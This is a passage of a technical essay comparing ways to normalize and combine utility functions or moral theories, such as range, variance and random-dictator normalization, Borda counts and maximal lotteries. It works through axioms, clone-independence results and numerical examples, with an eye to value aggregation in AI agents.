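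Börgers and Choo's own derivation shows more clearly what each axiom contributes. They begin with Harsanyi's weighted sum, put each person's utilities on a 0-to-1 scale, and ask what could make the weights vary. Under Harsanyi's theorem, a planner could almost ignore somebody with bad taste or, to protect a minority, give extra weight to somebody who disagrees with everyone else.

A separability axiom rules out the minority protection. It requires the rate at which the planner trades one person's utility for another's to depend only on those two people's preferences. If there are at least three people, each person's weight then depends only on that person's own preferences.

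An invariance axiom excludes the penalty for bad taste by requiring that these rates stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, as long as those options stay redundant. Roughly, a person's weight no longer depends on what other people want, so we can choose the others' preferences to make a given option redundant. We can then change the person's utility for that option without affecting the weight. Repeating this can turn any set of preferences into any other, so the weight is constant. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

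The theorem applies only when there are more than six times as many options as people, and it excludes some profiles, including any in which somebody is indifferent among all the options. Börgers and Choo treat the axioms as a description of what a planner's choices might reveal, and don't argue that a planner ought to satisfy them.

### Comparable options

Peitler and Schlag cover every profile by using a broader notion than redundancy. They call an option *comparable* to a set of other options if, for each input, some lottery over the set is exactly as good as the option. The lottery can differ between inputs, so the condition is only that no input ranks the option above or below everything in the set. A job worth 9 under both U and V is comparable to A, B and C. It isn't redundant, because any lottery over A, B and C that is worth 9 under U is worth at most 1.1 under V.

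Suppose that there are *n* inputs and at least 2*n* + 4 possible options, and that the result must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, strong Pareto and anonymity. Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems:

- Keep IIA in full, but weaken menu independence so that it covers only the removal of options that are comparable to the rest of the menu. A procedure meets all these conditions if and only if it adds the inputs after rescaling each so that its worst option *on the menu* gets 0 and its best gets 1.
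- Keep menu independence in full, but weaken IIA so that changes in preferences about unavailable options must not matter only if those options are comparable, before and after the change, to all the other possible options. A procedure meets all these conditions if and only if it adds the inputs after rescaling each over *all possible options*.

With two inputs, the theorems need eight possible options, though the menu can be smaller. Peitler and Schlag also show that with fewer than 2*n* + 1 possible options (five for two inputs), other procedures satisfy the same axioms. The condition about redundant options is too weak to replace either of their weakened conditions, which is why Dhillon and Mertens also need monotonicity and continuity.

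The proof uses *polar* options, each of which is the best on the menu for one input and the worst for all the others. If the menu consists of one polar option for each input, all the options must tie. Swapping two inputs has the same effect as swapping their polar options, so anonymity and neutrality together rule out ranking one above the other. Peitler and Schlag derive neutrality for this case, rather than assuming it, by adding a duplicate of each of two polar options and then removing the originals.

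In the running example without D, A is already polar for U, because it is worth 10 to U and 0 to V. Let Q be an option worth 0 to U and 10 to V.

1. On a menu of just A and Q, the two options tie.
2. B and C are comparable to A and Q, since all the utilities lie between 0 and 10. Adding B and C therefore doesn't break the tie.
3. B is better than Q for U and equally good for V, so strong Pareto ranks B above Q, and therefore above A.
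4. Q is comparable to A, B and C, so removing it leaves B above A.

By IIA, the conclusion holds even if nobody could have chosen an option like Q. The general proof takes any menu and adds a polar option for each input. Since the polar options tie, Harsanyi's weights must be equal once the inputs are on the 0-to-1 scale.

D is not comparable to A, B and C. A is the worst of the three for V, at 0, so no lottery over them can be worth −10 to V, as D is. The weakened version of menu independence therefore lets D change how A and B rank. In the proof, A is no longer polar once D is on the menu, because V has a worse option. U's polar option would now be worth 10 to U and −10 to V. U's weight must be twice V's for this option to tie with V's polar option, which is worth 0 to U and 10 to V. The raw totals are then 20 for A and 12 for B.

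Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining, where each person's fair share depends on what the group can achieve. For policymaking, they recommend rescaling over all possible options, because policymakers often make a series of yes-or-no decisions that should be consistent with one another. An agent that pursues a single utility function over time is in a similar position.

Peitler and Schlag also apply the menu version to a single person by treating the person at each time as a separate input. Suppose someone divides a sum of money between two periods and in each period gets satisfaction equal to the square root of what they spend. The earlier self counts later satisfaction at half its value, and the later self doesn't care about the past. The earlier self would like to spend 80% early, while the later self would have saved everything. Relative utilitarianism recommends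 spending 28% early and 72% later. The later period gets more because the earlier self enjoys looking forward to it, whereas the later self gets nothing from looking back. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether it is plausible that the later self doesn't care about the past.

### An impartiality axiom for two people

Dhillon and Mertens, Börgers and Choo, and Peitler and Schlag all compare what a procedure does at different profiles. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same sum using only one profile. They assume Harsanyi's conditions with strong Pareto, and that for every person there are two lotteries that differ in value only for that person. Their additional axiom requires two lotteries to tie when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

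Karni and Weymark score each lottery by the chance of getting the person's best option, and otherwise the worst, that would be exactly as good as the lottery. The strength of a preference between two lotteries is the difference between their scores. In the running example without D, compare A with a gamble that has a 7/8 chance of B and a 1/8 chance of C. For U, A scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.0875. For V, A scores 0 and the gamble scores 0.9125. The two preferences are opposite and both have a strength of 0.9125, so A and the gamble must tie. Both inputs rank B above C, so B is better than the gamble and therefore better than A.

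The axiom supports range normalization only because Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference on a scale from a person's worst option to their best. If we measured it in standard deviations, the same axiom would support variance normalization. Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgment, say that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and don't claim that it is the only possible measure.

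### The case for variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord start instead from the *principle of equal say*, the idea that moral theories with equal credence should have equal influence on the agent's decisions. They first use it to reject the max-mean and mean-min rules, which treat mirror-image theories unequally. For example, suppose a theory assigns 1 to nine options and 0 to the tenth, and its mirror image assigns 0 to the nine and 1 to the tenth. The max-mean rule divides the first theory by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, so the same gap counts nine times as much in the first.

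In their case against range normalization, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory, on which lying is always wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalization, a lie is as bad for the absolutist theory as turning ten billion happy lives into lives of agony is for the utilitarian one. If the family has four members, and a happy life is as good as a life of agony is bad, saving them is worth about one five-billionth of the utilitarian range. Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

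Variance normalization helps because the two theories distribute their values differently. If the absolutist theory divides options into two equally large groups, its standard deviation is half its range, the maximum possible. Most ordinary options have about the same value under the utilitarian theory, so its standard deviation is a tiny fraction of its range, and dividing by it gives ordinary stakes much more weight. But the benefit depends on what share of options is forbidden. If only one option in 10,000 involves a lie, the gap between lying and not lying is a hundred standard deviations, and the absolutist theory regains much of its influence.

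MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make equal say precise in two ways. In one, a theory has no say if it gives every option the same value, and its say grows with its distance from the nearest such uniform theory. We can measure this distance in several ways:

| Distance from the nearest uniform theory | U | V | Method supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the summed squared differences | 7.79 | 7.26 | Variance |
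| Sum of the absolute differences | 10 | 10 | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| Largest difference | 5 | 5 | Range |

The method in the middle row divides each input by the average distance of its options from the median option. Range normalization is therefore also a form of equal say. MacAskill and his coauthors prefer the ordinary Euclidean distance in the top row because it treats all directions in the space of theories alike, but admit it isn't obviously the right choice.

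The other version of equal say comes from the study of voting power. Suppose we don't know how the agent's credence is divided among theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this reverses the agent's choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them in that theory. Giving every theory the same chance of deciding the outcome therefore means equalizing the mean difference. We could instead equalize the expected gain according to each theory, which is the chance of a reversal times the gap, and so is proportional to the squared gap. The average squared gap is twice the variance, so this requires variance normalization.

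Variance is the only method that both versions can support, and MacAskill and his coauthors tentatively conclude that it is the best. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds the practical reason that an agent can estimate a variance from a sample of its policies, whereas it must find the best and worst policies to calculate the range.

However, variance normalization fails Peitler and Schlag's weakened form of menu independence. Suppose we add a fourth option, worth 4 to U and 10 to V. It is comparable to the other three, so the ranking of A and B should stay the same. The ranking does stay the same under range normalization, but A overtakes B by 2.57 to 2.54 under variance normalization. Copying an option also changes the variance but not the range.

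MacAskill and his coauthors consider an objection to the principle of equal say. It holds that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. The same objection applies to one person's values, since it isn't unfair to give a passing whim less say than a lifelong ambition. Armstrong's agenda needs its separate weights to preserve that difference after the rescaling.

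### Normalizing within each decision or across them

Like the Borda rule, each of these methods has a *narrow* version, which sets the units from the current options alone, and a *broad* one, which uses every option the agent might face. Peitler and Schlag's menu version is narrow. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that every narrow method based on a statistic of this kind can produce cycles. Their example has three theories with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

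| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow method uses only which option each theory prefers, so it gives every theory's preference the same size. The choice then depends on the total credence in the theories that favor each option. The agent chooses y over x and z over y, each with 0.7 of the credence, and x over z with 0.6. If it set the units once, using the range over all three options, x would score 0.45, y 0.5 and z 0.55, and it would choose the higher-scoring option in each pair.

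Broad methods also allow a theory to have more at stake in some decisions than in others. Whether to tell a small lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow method gives both the same stake in the choice. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer broad methods. Their version averages the spread across all the decisions the agent might face, weighting each by the probability the agent assigned to it before learning anything. This keeps the units fixed as the agent learns more.

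Such a method is hard to use because we would have to know roughly where an option stands among all possible options. They reply that they are describing which choice is right, and that finding a practical method is a separate question. But someone designing an AI can't put off that question, because the AI has to compute the result.

Fixing the units in advance has another drawback, which a commenter raised under Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. Suppose the universe has room for either 1 or 1,000 units of life, with equal probability. Controlling the future is worth 1 to total utilitarianism in the small universe and 1,000 in the large one, but always 1 to some rival theory. The expected value for total utilitarianism is 500.5, so we divide its values by that. Control is then worth about 0.002 to total utilitarianism in the small universe and about 2 in the large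 one, compared with 1 to the rival in both. After learning the universe's size, the agent would either put nearly all its effort into the rival or give priority to total utilitarianism. Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size, but he noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in larger universes.

### Extortion and remote extremes

Rescaling prevents anyone from overshadowing the others by reporting enormous utilities, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out, but it doesn't stop every lie. In the running example without D, U could turn B's victory over A into a tie by pretending that B is as bad as C.

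Armstrong objects to range normalization mainly because it depends on the worst option, which seems to invite extortion. In the example with D, A beats B as soon as V values D below about −1.1. If D is worth −90 to V, V's preference for B over A counts for only 0.1, against 0.9 for U's preference for A over B. Someone who wanted A could therefore reduce V's weight just by making something terrible for V possible, without carrying it out. Max-mean normalization reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because a terrible option also lowers the mean.

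A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objected that the range lets extremely unlikely situations determine what the agent does. Armstrong answered that the extremes are the expected utilities of the agent's own best and worst policies, not the best and worst conceivable outcomes, so a remote catastrophe matters only to the extent that the agent could bring it about. This answer is good for an ordinary person with limited power but weaker for an advanced AI, whose worst policy might be catastrophic. It also means that the same human values would get different weights in a more capable system.

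The same commenter pointed out the opposite problem, that a theory under which bad outcomes hardly matter gets an overwhelming weight. Rescaling invariance makes this hard to avoid because we can't tell from the numbers that what matters under a theory is trivial, as in the earlier case of the sandwich and the life.

### Letting the favorites set the scale

One way to deal with D is to ignore dominated options. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow saw in 1951 that such options can affect a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own measure rescales utilities over the Pareto frontier, which contains only the options where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the running example, B dominates C and D, so only A, B and the lotteries between them remain. U then runs from 1 to 10 and V from 0 to 10, whether or not D is on the list.

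Armstrong's random-dictator normalization uses only the inputs' favorite options. Suppose input *i* has weight *p*ᵢ, and let *f*ᵢ be its favorite. The random dictator picks an input with these probabilities and chooses that input's favorite. Armstrong then divides each *u*ᵢ by

*u*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ) − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*u*ᵢ(*f*ⱼ),

which is what input *i* would gain by taking over from the random dictator, and adds the results using the weights *p*ᵢ. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he recommends this as a replacement for the random policy in max-mean normalization, since a random policy includes options that no input would consider sensible.

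With two equally weighted inputs, however, the method always makes their favorites tie. The random dictator picks each favorite half the time, so each input's divisor is half the amount it loses when the other's favorite replaces its own. After rescaling, that loss is 2 for both inputs, so moving from one favorite to the other takes 2 from one input, adds 2 to the other, and leaves the total unchanged. In the running example, U's divisor is (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 and V's is (10 − 0)/2 = 5. A gets 10/4.5 = 2.22, and B gets 1/4.5 + 10/5 = 2.22. Rescaling over the Pareto frontier produces the same tie, because each input's favorite on the frontier is the other's worst option there.

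The method can still choose a compromise. The job worth 9 to both inputs would score 3.8 and win. One commenter worried that a random dictator would never choose everybody's second choice. Armstrong replied that the random dictator only sets the units and doesn't make the decision. Suppose each of *n* inputs assigns 1 to its own favorite, ½ to a shared second choice and 0 to everything else. After the common factor cancels, each favorite scores 1 and the shared second choice scores *n*/2, so it wins whenever there are more than two inputs. However, the method doesn't prevent inputs from being deliberately misreported.

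Unequal weights cause a different problem, which Armstrong describes as the rich getting richer. Suppose U has a weight of 0.9 and V has 0.1. The random dictator usually picks the option that maximizes U, so U's expected value is already close to its maximum. U is divided by this small gap, which increases its influence, and then multiplied by 0.9 in the weighted sum. In a choice between the best option for U and the best option for V, U therefore counts 81 times as much as V instead of 9 times. Armstrong considered adjusting the weights, for instance by using their square roots, but found that the obvious fixes made the result discontinuous. Several inputs that roughly agree get a similar boost at the expense of one that doesn't.

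### Should a dollar be worth the same to everyone?

All of these methods discard any information in the original units. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives a case where that seems wrong. Two people want the same item, and one would pay $100 for it and the other $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the person who would pay more, but rescaling invariance requires us to treat the case as if both would pay $50.

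The proposal mentioned earlier, to give a dollar the same value under every moral theory, uses this kind of information. It came from the commenter who disliked remote extremes and wanted the weights to depend on the agent's actual situation. For theories under which money has no value, the commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a small slice of everything the agent owns. The commenter answered Armstrong's objection about local properties by saying that most decisions concern local changes anyway, and that local and global properties are connected, since extra dollars generally become less useful as more are allocated to a theory.

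The proposal has a problem even when every theory cares about money, because it can justify whatever split of spending the agent already has. Suppose the agent currently spends $90 on one theory and $10 on another. If the next dollar is set to be worth the same to both, moving a dollar between them gains about as much as it loses. If extra dollars are also worth less and less to each theory, the current split is the best one by this measure. The same would be true of a split of $50 and $50, or of $10 and $90, if the agent had started there. The method therefore gives no reason to drain a theory of its money, as the commenter feared, but it also gives no reason to restore money that a theory has lost by accident.

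The same commenter also suggested that the agent could give each theory an equal share of its resources for now and leave the rest of the negotiation until people better understand how to combine values. That would keep the choice of units open, but an agent that has to rank A and B today still needs some units to do it.

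## What happens when an option is duplicated?

Four of the five standard normalizations divide an input by a quantity that involves an average over the options. That average depends on how often each kind of option appears on the list, and whoever describes the decision can make the list longer. For example, someone who could take the dull job near their parents might be able to start on a Monday or a Tuesday. If the day makes no difference to either ambition or attachment to family, the job could be listed as one option or as two.

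### Two definitions of a clone

Armstrong's axiom of *cloning indifference*, in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, requires that deleting a duplicate strategy leave the combined utility function unchanged on the remaining strategies. Two strategies *s*₁ and *s*₂ are duplicates if *u*(*s*₁) = *u*(*s*₂) for every utility function *u* in which the agent has any credence.

Voting theory has an older axiom with a similar name, *independence of clones*. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman defined *clones* as a group of candidates such that no voter ranks an outsider between two of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if deleting one member of such a group changes neither whether the group wins nor whether any particular outsider wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) introduces the axiom with the 1934 election for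 governor of Oregon. The Democrat won with 116,677 votes, against 86,923 for the official Republican and 95,519 for a Republican who had narrowly lost the primary and ran as an independent.

The two definitions can disagree about which options are clones. In the running example, where U = (10, 1, 0) and V = (0, 10, 3), U ranks the jobs A, B, C and V ranks them B, C, A. Neither puts A between B and C, so B and C are clones in Tideman's sense. They are not clones in Armstrong's sense, because V values B at 10 and C at 3. Range normalization over the menu fails Tideman's test here, since deleting C turns B's 1.1 to 1 lead over A into a tie. This seems like a weak objection to range normalization, because Tideman's definition suits rankings, which contain no distances. Applied to utilities, it treats a job around the corner and a bad job hours away as near-duplicates just because no other job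 on the list ranks between them.

### Clones and the choice of units

Armstrong's test is less demanding, but most of the normalizations fail it. The table gives the totals for A and B before and after someone adds clones in his sense:

| Normalization | Clones added | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | any number of any option | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Max-mean | one of A | 1.58 | 1.92 | 2.11 | 1.69 |
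| Mean-min | one of A | 2.73 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 3.27 |
| Mean-difference | one of B | 2.25 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| Variance | two of B | 2.22 | 2.61 | 2.69 | 2.61 |

Under max-mean, cloning A raises U's average from 3.67 to 5.25. This shrinks U's divisor, the gap between its average and its maximum of 10, from 6.33 to 4.75, so U counts for more. V's average falls, so V counts for less. Mean-min divides by the gap between the average and the minimum instead, so the same clone has the opposite effect and A loses its lead.

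Under variance normalization, cloning B makes B lose. U prefers A to B by 9 and V prefers B to A by 10, so A wins once U's weight is more than 10/9 of V's. U rates B almost as low as C, so extra copies of B concentrate U's values near the bottom. Two clones reduce U's standard deviation from 4.50 to 3.72 while V's barely changes, which raises the ratio of U's weight to V's from 0.93 to 1.15. A single clone still leaves B ahead by 2.53 to 2.46. As more clones are added, the ratio approaches 1.35, so A stays ahead.

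Cloning an option doesn't affect range normalization, because a clone can't change a maximum or a minimum. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong finds that range normalization is the only one of the five with this property, and calls it the "dumbest" of them. A clone is the simplest kind of redundant option, so the axioms of Dhillon and Mertens and of Peitler and Schlag already require that adding one leave the ranking unchanged.

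Random-dictator normalization also passes. It divides each input by what that input would gain from replacing the random dictator, so the divisors depend only on the values the inputs assign to each input's favorite option. Cloning A gives U two favorites, but V assigns 0 to both, so the divisors stay at 4.5 for U and 5 for V whichever one is chosen as U's favorite.

### Clones in a Borda count

Suppose 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a. With one point for each option ranked below, a wins by 62 to 38. Now add b₂, which every voter ranks just below b:

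| | Points from each of the 62 | Points from each of the 38 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 124 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 138 |
| b₂ | 0 | 1 | 38 |

The new candidate gives b another point over a from each voter who prefers b, and the other voters' margins don't change. Each further clone does the same. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) concludes that enough clones of b can overturn any Borda win of a over b, as long as at least one voter prefers b. If 99 voters preferred a and one preferred b, it would take 99 clones.

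These are clones in Tideman's sense only, since everybody prefers b to b₂. Exact copies can change a Borda result as well. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend the Borda rule for someone who is undecided between moral theories that only rank options. One of their examples is Jason, a manager who must hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other options for work, B is a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and C is a young Black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason's credences are:

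| 30% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | C | A |
| C | A | B |

An option's score under a theory is the number of options below it minus the number above it. When the scores are weighted by credence, C gets 0.2, A gets 0 and B gets −0.2, so Jason should hire C. Suppose another graduate applies who is exactly as good as B according to all three theories. A's score rises to 0.4 and C's falls to 0, so Jason should now hire A. A gains because theories with 70% of his credence rank A above B, and that comparison now counts twice.

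### Giving clones a shared weight

One repair is to give each option a weight and split that weight equally among the option and its clones. Suppose A, B and C each have a weight of one third. If two clones of B join the list, the three copies of B get one ninth each. Every weighted average then stays the same, and under variance normalization B still leads 2.61 to 2.22. Mathematicians call such an assignment of weights a *measure*.

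In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, the interviewer points out that the Borda rule is "extremely sensitive to how one individuates options". MacAskill's solution is a measure over the set of all possible options, which gives each option a weight. An option's score under a theory is then the total weight of the options ranked below it minus the total weight of those ranked above it. If the two graduates have a weight of one sixth each and the other options one third each, C wins again.

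MacAskill and his coauthors reject voting rules that are already independent of clones, such as Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, because they violate a condition called Updating Consistency. If a theory and the combined ranking both place x above y, then gaining credence in that theory should not reverse that order. In their example, a military commander is choosing among four plans, and both rules at first select plan D. The commander then hears new arguments for a theory that ranks D above B. As her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4, both rules switch from D to B. The Borda rule avoids such reversals, so MacAskill keeps it and tries to solve the problem of clones separately.

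Choosing the weights is difficult. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong describes an agent that gets one option by typing "A", another by typing "B'", and nothing by typing anything else. Random typing would produce "A" more often than "B'" because it is shorter, but it would be odd to conclude that A deserves more weight. He also asks what to do if A leads to twenty later choices and B leads to none. We could weight all 21 options equally, or give B as much weight as the other twenty together. Elsewhere he suggests that the weights might depend on each policy's complexity. That alone wouldn't solve the problem of clones, because a clone would add its own weight instead of sharing the original's.

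Options are propositions that the agent can make true, so one could weight each option by the agent's credence that it will choose it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The credence in "takes the job" equals the credence in "takes it and starts on Monday" plus the credence in "takes it and starts on Tuesday", so describing one option as two splits its weight automatically. However, these credences change as the agent learns and decides. An agent might have to choose A even though it knows that choosing A would shift the weights and make it wish it had chosen B. The paper therefore turns again to the agent's *fundamental prior*, its credences before learning anything. This prior is just a psychological fact about the agent on a subjective view of probability, while rationality constrains it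 on an objective view. MacAskill and his coauthors admit that different people will have different priors, but reply that combining people's preferences requires a single set of probabilities anyway.

The prior keeps the weights fixed when an option is duplicated, but the choice of prior can change the result as much as the clones did. If B is three times as likely as each of A and C, the averages are the same as when the list contained three copies of B, and A wins under variance normalization. In the hiring example, if A and C have equal weight, A beats C when B's weight exceeds either of theirs by more than a third. Whether Jason should hire the single mother then depends on how many possible applicants resemble the graduate, which isn't relevant under any of his three theories. The prior stops people from changing the result by repeating an entry, but it requires a judgment about how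 much each option matters to the scale, which the inputs don't supply.

### Maximal lotteries

Some procedures pass the test without weights on the options. The one with the strongest theoretical support returns an unbeaten mixture of the options, as pairwise utilitarianism does. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes it as a game between two players who each pick an option. The first player's payoff is the *majority margin*, the share of voters who prefer the first player's option minus the share who prefer the second player's. A player who draws from the mixture, called a *maximal lottery*, never loses on average, whatever the opponent picks. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists.

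Jason's credences can serve as votes. The margins form a cycle:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

The maximal lottery picks A with probability 1/5 and B and C with probability 2/5 each. Its expected margin against every option is zero. Against A, it loses 2/5 × 0.4 from B and gains the same from C. Against B, it gains 1/5 × 0.4 from A and loses 2/5 × 0.2 from C. Against C, it loses 1/5 × 0.4 from A and gains 2/5 × 0.2 from B. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets the least because the margin between B and C is the smallest.

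If the second graduate applies, the table gains a row and a column identical to B's. A player gains nothing from having two ways to make the same move, so the two graduates together have a 2/5 chance and the others' chances don't change. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it.

This procedure also ignores strength of preference, which limits its use for combining utilities. In the running example with U and V as two voters, A ties with both B and C, and B beats C. Every lottery between A and B is then maximal, so the procedure narrows the choice no further than the Pareto condition does. It also returns a lottery, and a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent has no reason to prefer a lottery to its best outcome.

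### Which clone should win?

Independence of clones doesn't determine which member of a group should win. Berker and colleagues give an election with 12 voters:

| 3 voters | 2 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
| a₂ | a₁ | c | a₂ |
| b | b | a₂ | a₁ |
| c | c | a₁ | b |

Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. It eliminates a₂, then c, then b, so a₁ wins. If a₂ had never run, a₁ would still have won, as independence of clones requires. But nine of the twelve voters prefer a₂ to a₁.

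*Composition consistency*, which Laffond and coauthors introduced in 1996, is a stronger requirement. A rule must give the same result whether we apply it to all the candidates at once or in two steps, first to the groups of clones, with each group treated as a single candidate, and then within the winning group. Instant-runoff voting fails in the example because the two steps select {a₁, a₂} and then a₂, but a₂ does not win when all the candidates are considered at once. Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency implies independence of clones, and that Schulze's method also satisfies only the weaker condition. Ranked Pairs satisfies both if one fixed voter breaks all ties, but this gives that voter a special role.

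Berker and colleagues also show how to convert any neutral voting rule into a composition-consistent one. Their algorithm arranges the candidates in a tree of nested clone groups, then applies the original rule at each branching from the top down. The new rule stays anonymous if the original was, and it still elects any candidate who beats all the others by a majority. But it can lose monotonicity, the property that a winner who moves up in someone's ranking still wins. This is because the move may break up a group of clones.

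No rule that returns whole rankings can be both anonymous and composition-consistent. For example, two voters might have the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a. By symmetry, a rule that compares any two of these options must declare a tie and return both orders. Since a and b are clones, c must come first or last in every ranking that the rule returns. But b and c are also clones, so the rule must return a, c, b, which has c in the middle. Berker and colleagues note that assuming an odd number of voters avoids the problem. A procedure that returns a utility function can also avoid it in this example by giving all three options the same number.

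Under composition consistency, a lottery gives each member of a group the group's probability multiplied by the probability that member would have if the group's members were the only options. If most of Jason's credence slightly favors the first graduate over the second, the maximal lottery gives the first graduate the group's whole 2/5.

Choosing a random voter's favorite is independent of clones but fails this stronger test. If half the voters rank a, b₂, b and the other half rank b, b₂, a, the rule picks a or b with equal probability. The voters are evenly split between b and b₂, so those two should get 1/4 each, but b₂ is never picked because the rule doesn't use the first half's ranking of b and b₂.

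### Merging two electorates

The commander's case suggests that resistance to clones conflicts with responding sensibly to changes in credence. Brandl and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their condition of *population consistency* requires that if two separate electorates both choose some result, the combined electorate must choose it too. The Borda rule satisfies this condition but is not independent of clones. They prove that no rule without lotteries can be both population-consistent and independent of clones, given background assumptions such as continuity and the rarity of ties. Without the assumption about ties, a rule could satisfy both conditions by returning every option except those that are worse for everyone than some other option, but it would hardly ever settle a disagreement.

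The conflict disappears when rules can return lotteries over the options. The rule that returns all maximal lotteries is the only one that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. It is also the only one that satisfies population consistency, independence of clones, and the requirement to choose any option that beats all the others by a majority. Without the majority requirement, picking a random voter's favorite would also qualify.

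The original proof described an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to finite numbers of voters and weakens the continuity assumption. The theorem still requires infinitely many possible options. With only five, for example, another rule satisfies the same axioms and sometimes returns additional lotteries.

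The drawback is that a maximal lottery sometimes has to choose at random, and this happens more often as the number of options grows. In a simulation that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters whose preferences depend on their distance from each option, some option beat all the others in 98% of cases when there were three options but only 59% when there were fifty. The maximal lottery has to randomize in the remaining cases. An agent choosing among a vast number of policies might therefore have to randomize most of the time.

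### Approximate clones

Exact clones are rare in practice. Two jobs that differ only in their starting day may differ very slightly in value, and adding a near-copy can still change the result of a procedure a lot even if the procedure passes the exact test. For example, variance normalization passes Armstrong's test by construction if we first merge all options that have identical utilities. But if U assigns one copy of B a utility a thousandth higher than B's, and the other a thousandth lower, the procedure no longer merges B with either copy or the copies with each other, and A wins by about 2.69 to 2.61.

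Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studies the same problem for rankings, where two candidates are approximate clones if nearly all voters rank them next to each other. He proves that any rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates must fail, however small the exceptions. Take 101 voters:

| 50 voters | 50 voters | 1 voter |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | a |
| b | b | c |
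| c | a | b |

Everyone ranks b and c next to each other, and all but one voter rank a and b next to each other. If a wins, its approximate clone b should win when a withdraws, but c beats b by 51 to 50. If b wins, c should win when b withdraws, but a beats c by 51 to 50. If c wins, b should win when c withdraws, but a beats b by the same margin.

This test may be too strict, since the last voter ranks a first and b last. Delemazure also tries a weaker version, requiring only that one of the two approximate clones can withdraw without affecting whether the pair wins. Instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method still fail it when there are four or more candidates. In practice the problem seems smaller. He examined Scottish local elections, figure-skating competitions and votes in small deliberating groups, and found that the closer two candidates were to being exact clones, the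 less often removing one changed the outcome, especially under rules that are independent of exact clones.

Maximal lotteries have the same weakness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that an approximate clone can change the lottery no matter how close the copy is, which matters when the options are a language model's many rewordings of one answer. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer x to y, so the maximal lottery picks x for certain. Then y₂, a trivially better version of y, becomes available. If two of the 51 were almost indifferent between x and y, the improvement may win them over. In that case 51 people prefer y₂ to x, and the lottery picks y₂ for certain. This can happen even if x is far better for its other 49 supporters, because a majority margin doesn't measure how strongly people prefer an option.

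Random-dictator normalization passes the exact test, but adding a near-copy can still change its results abruptly. If a job E is added, worth 9.9 to U and 8 to V, A is still U's favorite, and E wins with a total of 3.8 against 2.22 each for A and B. If a near-copy of E is then added, worth 10.1 to U and 8 to V, it replaces A as U's favorite. V now loses much less when U is the dictator, so V's divisor falls from 5 to 1 and V's influence grows fivefold. B then ties with the near-copy for first place at 10.22, ahead of E. The method is sensitive to small changes whenever one input values two options almost equally and another input values them very differently.

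Range normalization is less sensitive to near-copies. If a new option's value is within ε of an existing option's under every input, no input's range can change by more than ε. In the running example, adding a near-copy of A worth 10.1 under U and −0.1 under V extends both ranges to 10.1, but B still leads by 1.10 to 1.00.

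## What happens when a value is duplicated or values are regrouped?

Adding a copy of an option does not affect range normalization, but adding a copy of a value can change the result. In the running example, where U = (10, 1, 0) and V = (0, 10, 3), B beats A by 1.1 to 1. If U appears twice in the profile, A wins with 2.0, against 1.2 for B and 0.3 for C.

Whether A should win depends on why U appears twice. If a newcomer shares U, two of the three people prefer A, and most of us would accept the change. But if the AI has recorded one person's ambition twice, once as "career success" and once as "making a name for myself", B should still win.

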